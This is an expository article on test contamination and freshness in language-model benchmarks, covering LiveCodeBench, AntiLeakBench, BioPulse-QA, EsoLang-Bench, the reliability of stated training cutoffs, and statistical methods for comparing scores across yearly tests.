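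A steady score does not show that a developer's stated cutoff is right. The Claude 3 models had a stated cutoff of August 2023, after the earliest LiveCodeBench problems were published, yet their scores were not noticeably lower on problems published after that date. The models may not have trained on the earlier problems, or may have trained on them without memorising the solutions.

Jain and colleagues also compared LiveCodeBench's easy problems with an extended version of HumanEval, a static programming test. Base models and commercial models scored about the same on both, but many fine-tuned downloadable models did much better on HumanEval. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Its developers may have fine-tuned it on exercises that resemble HumanEval.

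LiveCodeBench is now close to saturation. In June 2026, the best score on LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench* page was 93.5%, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. LLM Stats gives one score per model, but scores are comparable only if the models answered problems from the same period. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench* page puts leading models above 80% on the latest problems and reports that attention has shifted to SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro. Many evaluators have thus moved from a test that gains new problems to static tests, even though SWE-bench has leaked.

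LiveCodeBench could become harder without a new source of problems. Its first version used AtCoder's beginner contests and the two easiest divisions on Codeforces, and both sites also hold much harder contests. The benchmark can also be extended to other programming languages. LiveCodeBench requires solutions in Python, and *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to several other languages.

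### How reliable are stated cutoffs?

The training cutoff a developer states may not match the model's training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) looked for such mismatches using monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they measured the models' perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

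For three families of models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. For the RedPajama model, it was around mid-2019, although the developers had included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023. Recent web crawls contain many old copies of articles, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

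This mismatch matters to someone asking a model about current tax law, but it does not make a test question less fresh. Freshness depends on the newest text in the training data, whereas the effective cutoff reflects the most common version. For contamination, the dangerous error is stating a cutoff that is too early. If an evaluator took 2019 as RedPajama's cutoff, a question from 2021 would seem fresh, although the training data include web pages from January 2023. An average over thousands of articles would probably not reveal a small amount of later text.

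Such text can get in during later training stages. A developer may stop collecting web pages in June, fine-tune the model on programming problems from September and still give June as the cutoff. Test questions can also enter at this stage, as ZebraLogic puzzles did in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Other people can fine-tune a downloadable model long after its release, so the base model's cutoff does not apply to every model derived from it.

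Researchers sometimes use different cutoff dates for the same model. For GPT-4o, Jain and colleagues use November 2023, while *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses December 2023. Wu and colleagues also had to estimate the cutoffs of three of their 12 models because the developers had not published them. For one of these, Mistral 7B, the estimate is "2022", although the model came out in September 2023. If the true cutoff was later, some questions that seemed fresh for this model were not.

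For a model that anyone can download, the release date is a safer choice than the stated cutoff, but it also excludes many questions that are probably fresh. Llama 3.1 has a stated cutoff of December 2023 and came out in July 2024. At the rate LiveCodeBench collects problems, using the release date would have excluded about 270 problems from those seven months.

### Writing fresh questions without experts

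Contest organisers write LiveCodeBench's problems, but most subjects have no weekly contest. In those subjects, researchers can use a program or a language model to generate questions about recent events or documents. AntiLeakBench asks about facts that have changed, such as which team a footballer plays for. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) uses new medical documents, which makes it the closest of these tests to BioASQ.

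| | AntiLeakBench | BioPulse-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Source | changed facts in Wikidata, with Wikipedia articles | drug labels, clinical trial records and treatment guidelines |
| Period | 2022, and May 2023 to July 2024 | January 2024 to January 2025 |
| Questions written by | a program with templates | GPT-4o |
| Size | 1,909 questions about one fact and 1,384 about several linked facts | 922 original questions and 1,358 altered copies |
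| Human check | three students checked 200 questions | clinical experts reviewed questions and answers |
| Comparison with questions from before the cutoff | yes | no |

### AntiLeakBench: facts that have changed

Wikidata is a public database that stores facts in three parts, such as (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami), often with the dates when each fact started and stopped being true. Wu and colleagues' program sorts the facts about each subject by date and looks for changes after a given cutoff. For Messi, it finds that his team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023.

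The program then looks for a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that its summary mentions both Messi and the new team. It uses a template to write the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" and takes the gold answer and its synonyms from Wikidata. For harder questions, the program links several facts, for instance by asking who coaches Messi's team. It can also add irrelevant articles for the model to search through.

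The whole process is automated, so updating the test only requires a new copy of Wikidata. When the students checked 200 questions, about 97% of the answers were correct, and about 98% of the articles contained enough information to answer the question.

Wu and colleagues gave 12 models the questions together with the articles. Most of them did worse on facts that had changed after their cutoffs. In a multiple-choice version that included the outdated answer as an option, Mistral Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%.

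Wu and colleagues attribute the better results on older facts to contamination. The models could not have memorised the questions, because the program had only just generated them, but they could have already known the facts (prior knowledge) or seen the articles (source-text contamination).

Newer facts may also be harder because they contradict what a model has learned. If a model learned in training that Messi plays in Paris, it has to answer from the article instead. Mistral Nemo's outdated answers increased by slightly more than its correct answers fell, so this conflict could account for the whole drop. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking about recent facts that do not replace older ones, such as the first coach of a new team.

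Some models' scores began to fall before their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues suggest that people had not yet written much about the latest changes when developers collected the training data. Text can also appear before a change takes effect. Messi announced the move to Inter Miami several weeks before joining the club, so a model with a cutoff between those dates could have been trained on the news. The test is "strictly contamination-free", as Wu and colleagues call it, only if the cutoffs are accurate and news of a change does not come out early.

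### BioPulse-QA: recent medical documents

BioPulse-QA draws on 58 drug labels, 50 clinical trial records and 54 treatment guidelines. Bhattarai and colleagues chose documents dated after December 2023, the cutoff they give for all four models they tested. They were trying to keep the source texts, as well as the questions, out of the models' training data, whereas BioASQ experts can write a new question about an old article.

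GPT-4o wrote the questions from the documents, and a clinical expert removed vague or irrelevant ones. GPT-4o then answered the remaining questions. Two of the researchers checked answers that come directly from the text, and two people with clinical training checked those that require some inference. The paper says in one place that these reviewers checked all the questions and answers and in another that they checked a subset, and it does not report how many errors they found.

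The total of 2,280 question-answer pairs overstates the size of the test, because only 922 of the questions are original. Each drug label has six original questions and ten altered copies with different wording, typing errors, or a change to the patient's age or sex. The other documents have five or six original questions each. Many of the original questions may also be the same question asked about different documents, since the paper counts 42 questions, including the altered versions, and multiplies them by the number of documents. For example, "What is the maximum starting dose recommended for this drug?" would suit almost any label.

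The models received the relevant text with each question, as in Phase B of BioASQ. The scores are a form of F1, based on the overlap between a model's answer and the gold answer. OpenAI's o1 did best on drug labels (0.92) and guidelines (0.85). The best score on clinical trials was only 0.57, from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the study. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers but did not come first on any of the three sources, so writing them gave it no obvious advantage.

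The low scores on trials probably have little to do with medical knowledge. In the error analysis, 83 of 91 wrong answers were "Not available", although the information was in the text. Under the prompt, models had to give this answer when they could not find the information, and some may have used it too readily. F1 also penalises correct answers worded differently from the reference answer, and unlike BioASQ, BioPulse-QA has no experts who add missing synonyms after seeing the models' answers.

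Rewording the questions raised or lowered scores by up to 0.15. Typing errors usually made little difference, except to Llama's scores. Changing a patient's age or sex had almost no effect.

The study does not show whether using new documents made a difference, because it has no matching questions from before the cutoff. Testing the models without the documents would also have helped, as it did in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments with BioASQ, because if the models could still answer, the facts were not new to them.

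Some of the facts were old. One example in the paper asks for the starting dose of Iclusig, a leukaemia drug that the US approved in 2012. A new version of a drug label often repeats most of the previous one, so a model may have seen the answer without having seen the new label. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that medical knowledge builds up over decades and that related text may have been in the training data. AntiLeakBench handles this better because it checks that the fact itself has changed.

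The documents' dates are also weaker evidence against contamination than the paper suggests. The abstract describes the four models as older than the documents, but Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, when some of the documents had been public for months. The claim that Llama 3.1 did not train on those documents depends on Meta's stated cutoff. Bhattarai and colleagues plan regular updates but do not give a schedule. The newest documents in the 2026 paper date from early 2025, so many current models may have trained on all of them.

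If the purpose is only to prevent memorisation, new questions can be written from existing documents. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generate multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro works out a chain of reasoning from a chapter, then writes a question that requires it, and Claude Opus 4.6 checks the result. In random samples, experts found errors in 3% of the machine-learning questions and none of the finance questions. Models have probably trained on similar material, so they can draw on prior knowledge, but the researchers can generate new questions whenever the old ones leak.

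Automatically generated questions still need human checking, which is slow. The experts needed about 24 minutes per question, so reviewing 280 questions, the number in BioASQ's 2026 test, would take about 112 hours.

### Scoring models on new text

*Uncheatable Eval* avoids questions and gold answers altogether. It measures how well a model predicts newly published text, including news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. The July 2026 version has 7,000 samples, 500 from each of 14 categories, and compares 80 models. The measure comes from data compression, because a program can store a text in fewer bits if a model predicts it well:

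compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ P) / (8 × number of bytes)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. At a rate of 10%, the text would shrink to a tenth of its original size. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 6.0%.

This makes the test easy to replace, since nobody has to write or mark anything. Models with better compression rates on scientific papers and code tended to do better on MMLU, with a rank correlation of −0.88 (negative because a lower rate is better). But MMLU has leaked widely, so it is an imperfect check. The method also suits only base models, because compression does not measure how well a model follows instructions.

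According to the paper, even new text can be contaminated, because a page's publication date may be wrong or missing and the same text may have appeared elsewhere earlier. Code is an obvious risk, because programmers often copy old files into new projects.

### A refresh every six months

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is one of the few tests with fixed dates for its updates. It gives models 80 programming problems to solve in five deliberately awkward languages. Programs in Brainfuck, for example, use only eight symbols. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in any of the five languages was 11.2%, or nine problems. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

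Many of the problems are standard exercises that models have certainly seen in other languages. The test relies on programs in these five languages being scarce, which should make it hard for models to answer from memory. Sharma and Chopra expect this protection to weaken over time, so they plan to add at least 40 new private problems every six months and rerun all the models. They intend to write each set after the refresh date, so no existing model can have trained on it.

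They scheduled the first refresh for November 1, 2026, but do not appear to have announced any results by early December. The refresh may be late, or it may have happened without an announcement, since they do not plan to publish the problems.

The plan has two weaknesses even if the refreshes happen on time. Sharma and Chopra access the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to the companies hosting the models, so those companies would receive the private problems the first time a model attempts them. The leaderboard will also combine the public and private problems into one score. A model that had memorised solutions to the 80 public problems would still score well, and readers could not see separately how it did on the new ones.

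## What the cases share and where they differ

Short deadlines, hidden test sets and frequent new questions all protect against contamination, but they depend on different assumptions. The freshness argument depends on five, labelled in the table as new questions, secrecy before release, a known training cutoff, no near-copies online and no lookup of gold answers.

| Test | Who writes the questions | How often | Who sees them before scoring | Number | Assumptions it needs | What researchers have tested |
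|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (static) | hired writers | once, in 2021 | everyone | about 8,500 | fails on cutoff for current models | copies online; scores compared with GSM1k |
| BioASQ Task b, 2026 | biomedical experts | yearly, in four batches | entrants and their model providers | 280 | new questions, secrecy, no near-copies, no lookup; cutoff only for later reruns | scores before and after cutoffs; source texts in one corpus |
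| AIME 2025, as run by MathArena | contest organisers | yearly | students, then everyone | 30 | all five; cutoff only for models released after the contest | near-copies, found for 8 of 30 problems |
| WMT, 2025 | translators, working from published texts | yearly | entrants and model providers see the texts, not the translations | about 36,000 words of English | as for BioASQ, but for the translations only | planted source texts, with almost no effect |
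| ClinIQLink, 2025 | a language model, with medical students checking | one edition in 2025 | organisers and checkers | 4,978 | new questions, secrecy, no near-copies | none of the three |
| AIMO prize, third competition | organisers | about yearly | organisers | two sets of 50 | new questions, secrecy, no near-copies | none of the three |
| LiveCodeBench, May 2024 | programming contest sites | every week or two | everyone | 511 | all five, especially cutoff | scores month by month |

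Every test meant to stay fresh depends on there being no near-copies of its questions online, but only near-copies of AIME questions have been searched for directly. Nobody appears to have done the same for BioASQ. Secrecy is harder to check, because outsiders cannot see what organisers did with their drafts. It matters most for hidden tests, because their makers reuse the questions.

### How long a yearly test stays fresh

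BioASQ scheduled its 2026 questions for release between March 18 and April 29. It has run in the spring before; the 2024 tasks ran from January to May, according to *Overview of BioASQ 2024* (2025). Suppose the 2027 test also starts in mid-March, and a developer releases a new model every four months, each with training data that end five months before its release, about the same interval as for Claude Fable 5.

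| Model | Released | Training data end | Is the 2026 test fresh? | First clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | February 2026 | September 2025 | yes, because the model is older than the questions | March 2026 |
| B | June 2026 | January 2026 | yes, if the developer's date is right | the 2026 test, run late |
| C | October 2026 | May 2026 | no, it may have trained on the questions | March 2027 |
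| D | February 2027 | September 2026 | no, it may have trained on the questions | March 2027 |

Model C cannot be tested cleanly for five months, and by then model D has replaced it. Claude Fable 5.2, whose training data run to June 2026, is in the same position as model C. Until spring, any BioASQ score for such a model has to come from questions that may be in its training data.

If training data end g months before release, a yearly test is fresh for models released in the g months after it. Evaluators have to wait for the next test to evaluate models released in the remaining 12 − g months, which is seven months if g is five. An evaluator who does not trust stated cutoffs has to treat g as zero and wait for the next test for every model released after the last one.

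BioASQ could shorten the wait without writing more questions. Its four batches come out within six weeks, so they go stale at almost the same time. If the organisers released one batch every three months, a model with a five-month gap would always have at least one fresh batch. But a single batch of 60 or 80 questions would give a less precise score than all 280, and the experts would have to grade answers all year round.

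The wait for a new test is shorter in mathematics because contests take place at different times of year. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists contests from February, March, July, November and December, as well as monthly questions from new papers. A model released in October could be tested on a new contest in November. However, the November and December contests have only ten or twelve proofs, too few to compare models reliably, according to the paper.

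Forecasting tests can avoid the wait. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) presents a way to generate questions about any past date that its news archive covers. An evaluator can choose a date just after a model's cutoff and score the forecasts immediately, because the outcomes are already known. The models can search the web, so the method has to filter out every page published after the chosen date.

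### Three ways to compare scores across years

If the best score drops from one year to the next, the systems may be worse, the questions may be harder, or new question writers may have different habits. BioASQ's retrieval scores fell in 2026, when new experts wrote most of the questions. *The IWSLT Evaluation Campaign* (Bentivogli, Federico and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty in IWSLT, a yearly speech translation competition that began in 2004. Scores varied so much between test sets that they could hide the systems' progress.

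In a forecasting experiment reported in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in scores on individual questions, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%. Averaging over many questions removes much of this variation, but on a small test, a few unusually hard questions can still affect scores more than the choice of model does. The experiment had only seven models, and the paper warns against applying its result to all forecasting leaderboards.

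Suppose a yearly test has 100 questions. Last year's best system scored 60%, and this year's best scored 58% on new questions. There are three ways to find out whether systems have improved.

The simplest way to compare scores across years is to run an unchanged system on both tests. If an old system scored 40% last year and 30% this year, the new questions are probably harder. Assuming they lower every system's score by ten points, this year's best score of 58% is equivalent to 68% on last year's test, an improvement of eight points over last year's best score of 60%.

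The organisers could also keep some questions secret and reuse them the next year. Suppose 25 of the 100 questions are reused, and last year's best system got 15 of them right while this year's got 17. The score on those questions rises from 60% to 68%, again eight points, but the difference is only two questions.

The third way is statistical linking. Adding a fixed number of points stops working near the top of the scale, because a system with 95% this year would have scored an impossible 105% last year. Item response theory, a method developed for comparing school students who answer overlapping sets of questions, avoids this. In its simplest form, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d is

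P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

If a system answers a question correctly with probability P, its odds of a correct answer are P/(1 − P). If all the questions in a test are equally difficult, switching to a harder test divides every system's odds by the same factor. The old system's odds fell from 40/60 to 30/70, or from 0.67 to 0.43, so the factor is 1.56. This year's best system has odds of 58/42, or 1.38. Multiplying by 1.56 gives 2.15, which corresponds to a score of 68% on last year's test. A score of 95% this year would correspond to 97% on last year's test.

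Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so researchers estimate a separate difficulty for each question. They also need an anchor, which is a set of questions or test-takers that the tests share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models as anchors by having the same models answer every part of a large question set. This is easier with models than with people, who can rarely answer every question.

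Models used as anchors should be older than both tests. If they have memorised last year's questions, they will score too high on that test, and this year's will look harder than it is. The adjustment will then make newer systems look better than they are.

Linking scores across versions also needs many anchors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of a test from the evaluation group METR that estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. Across the seven models that took both versions, doubling the score on the old one corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The new version stretched the scale, so adding a constant would not convert the scores, even on a logarithmic scale.

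Whether the gaps between models widened from MMLU to MMLU-Pro depended on how Costa expressed the scores. In percentages, a one-point difference on MMLU corresponded to 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but on a scale based on odds, the change in score looked almost constant across models. Only six models had scores on both tests, and detecting a 10% stretch in the gaps would require an estimated 23 to 31. BioASQ had 151 systems in Task b in 2026, so it could reach that number if enough teams kept their old systems and ran them again.

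### Has any yearly challenge done this?

IWSLT tried two of these methods before large language models. To compare the years 2012 to 2015, Bentivogli and colleagues trained a standard system the same way each year and measured how far the best entrant beat it. The standard system still changed somewhat, because it used each year's new training data from the relevant subject area. They also left out cases where the best system's lead shrank, assuming that systems should not get worse over time and attributing the declines mainly to strong teams not returning. That explanation may be right, but leaving out the declines makes progress look steadier than it was.

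IWSLT also reused old tests. According to WIT3's *IWSLT 2013* (2013), the 2011 and 2012 tests served as "progressive test sets" for English–French and English–German, and the organisers released the reference translations separately. WIT3's *IWSLT 2015* (2015) lists the 2014 test in the same role for English–German. Reusing these tests would be risky for language models because the texts were TED talks, whose volunteer translations are freely available online.

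BioASQ also has an unchanged system, the OAQA baseline, but Nentidis and colleagues run it only on exact answers in Phase B, so it cannot show whether finding articles became harder in 2026. It is also much weaker than current entrants, so questions that are hard for OAQA may not be hard for a language model. A downloadable language model, stored with a fixed search program and copy of PubMed, would be a better choice, and the organisers could run it on every new test at little cost.

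None of the yearly challenges in the table appears to publish scores linked across years. Outsiders have made similar links for mathematics contests. Balunovic and colleagues used students' results to compare AIME 2024 with AIME 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses item response theory to predict how a model would do on tests it has not taken, then averages the model's results over all of MathArena's current tests. By this measure, the top score rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) also puts published scores from different tests, including the AIME, on a common scale.

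The closest example is ForecastBench, which is not yearly. It asks people and AI systems to predict future events, with a new round of about 500 questions every two weeks. Each forecast receives a Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjustment for difficulty:

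adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For example, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.04. If the question's difficulty is 0.10 and the average difficulty is 0.15, the adjusted score is 0.09, which is worse because the question was easier than average. For questions generated from databases, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from the scores of all the forecasting methods it has tested. Since March 2026, it has converted the results to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

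Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticises how the benchmark compares people with AI. The "Superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy, answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer different ones, so the comparison depends on the estimates of question difficulty. Good Judgment sells Superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but it is right that nobody has compared the two groups on the same recent questions.

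*MathDuels* (2026), a test in which models write problems for each other, also compares scores across runs. It keeps one reference model's rating fixed and measures the other models against it. This works only if the reference model stays the same.

### Is it fair to train on past tests?

BioASQ gives entrants its old questions to train on, while developers elsewhere try to keep old test questions out of their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a check of all 1,535 of its training tasks for overlap with 3,251 test items, including AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The policies differ because many researchers still use old AIME contests as tests, but BioASQ's official results come only from new questions.

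Training a system on old BioASQ questions can give it an advantage on a new test, although this is not contamination in the usual sense because the old questions are not on the new test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider this kind of practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They use "training on the test task" to mean any training that uses knowledge of how a test works but not the test's questions. They worry that some models get more practice than others, and their solution is to give every model the same amount.

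The researchers tested this on 56 models that had only been pre-trained. With the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point.

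Giving only some of the older models this practice created similar gaps, which disappeared when all of them received it. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when scored on the probabilities they gave to each possible answer, but they had a large advantage when the same questions appeared as multiple choice with the options listed. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice more likely explains the advantage.

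For GSM8K, though, the older models probably learned some mathematics as well as the format from 600,000 examples. Giving all models the same practice can therefore remove real differences in what they learned before the test, along with unfair ones.

BioASQ's shared training set is roughly the same remedy, since every team can practise on the same questions. This makes the competition fairer, although teams differ in how much they use the set. In Ateia and Kruschwitz's experiments with Mixtral, practice seemed to help mainly with format.

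The case against such practice is that a score may show how well a system has prepared for one test rather than how well it can do the task. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, count training examples of a task as contamination when researchers claim that a model can do the task with few or no examples. They compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets. On datasets released before the models' training data were collected, the models were more likely to beat a baseline that always chooses the most common answer. On newer datasets with no sign of leaked examples, they rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

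Models that other researchers had trained specifically for each task did about equally well on old and new datasets, which suggests that the newer ones aren't harder. The evidence from the training data is less clear. Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, was trained on 33 examples of one reasoning task and did 10.6% better on it than LLaMA. But Alpaca, another fine-tuned version, improved by 24.2% on a task for which the researchers found no examples in its training data. General training in following instructions may explain part of both gains. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are much better at new tasks.

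Li and Flanigan's objection applies less to BioASQ, which does not claim to test systems on tasks they have not practiced. The objection still matters if someone uses a BioASQ score to predict how well a system would answer other doctors' questions. If the system has learned which articles certain experts tend to choose, it will do worse with other experts. The fall in retrieval scores in 2026 is only weak evidence of this.

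BioASQ could measure the effect by testing the same system with and without practice on the old questions, using new questions from both experienced and new experts. If practice helped equally on both groups' questions, the system would have learned something general, but if it helped only on the experienced experts' questions, the system would have learned those experts' habits.

The problem also affects comparisons with people. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench now publishes the sources of its database questions, so developers can prepare for them, while the Superforecasters of 2024 had not seen such questions before. Even a perfect adjustment for question difficulty would not remove this difference in the opportunity to prepare.

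### Keeping some questions back

A test can also be new and fair to all entrants without measuring what its makers intend. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. The review assessed construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability a test is supposed to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

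The review cites the AIME as a convenient source of questions that may not represent mathematics as a whole. Students take the exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore does not show that a model can handle large numbers. New problems each year do not change this, because their arithmetic is kept simple too.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers test for contamination, keep some questions back for later use, and check whether the source texts or similar material are in common training corpora. They also warn that developers can overfit a popular benchmark even if its questions haven't leaked. For GSM8K, their worked example, they recommend adding held-out questions and a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes copies of a file easier to find in training data.

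The reviewers based these recommendations on their own judgement and did not test whether following them improves a benchmark. Most papers were examined by only one expert, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two experts examined.

BioASQ follows the recommendations only in part. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, not the organisers, searched a corpus for BioASQ's source texts, and the organisers eventually publish all the test questions. If the organisers withheld a random 40 of the 280 questions each year, they could later run a new model on both the published and the unpublished ones. The same experts would have written both sets in the same year, so a higher score on the published questions would suggest contamination rather than a difference in difficulty. The organisers could also use the unpublished questions to link one year's scores to the next.

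Forty questions would reveal only a large leak, because the standard error is about 8 percentage points for a model that gets half of them right. After five years there would be 200 questions, and the standard error would be 3.5 points. To keep the questions secret, the organisers would have to run the models themselves and use only downloadable ones.
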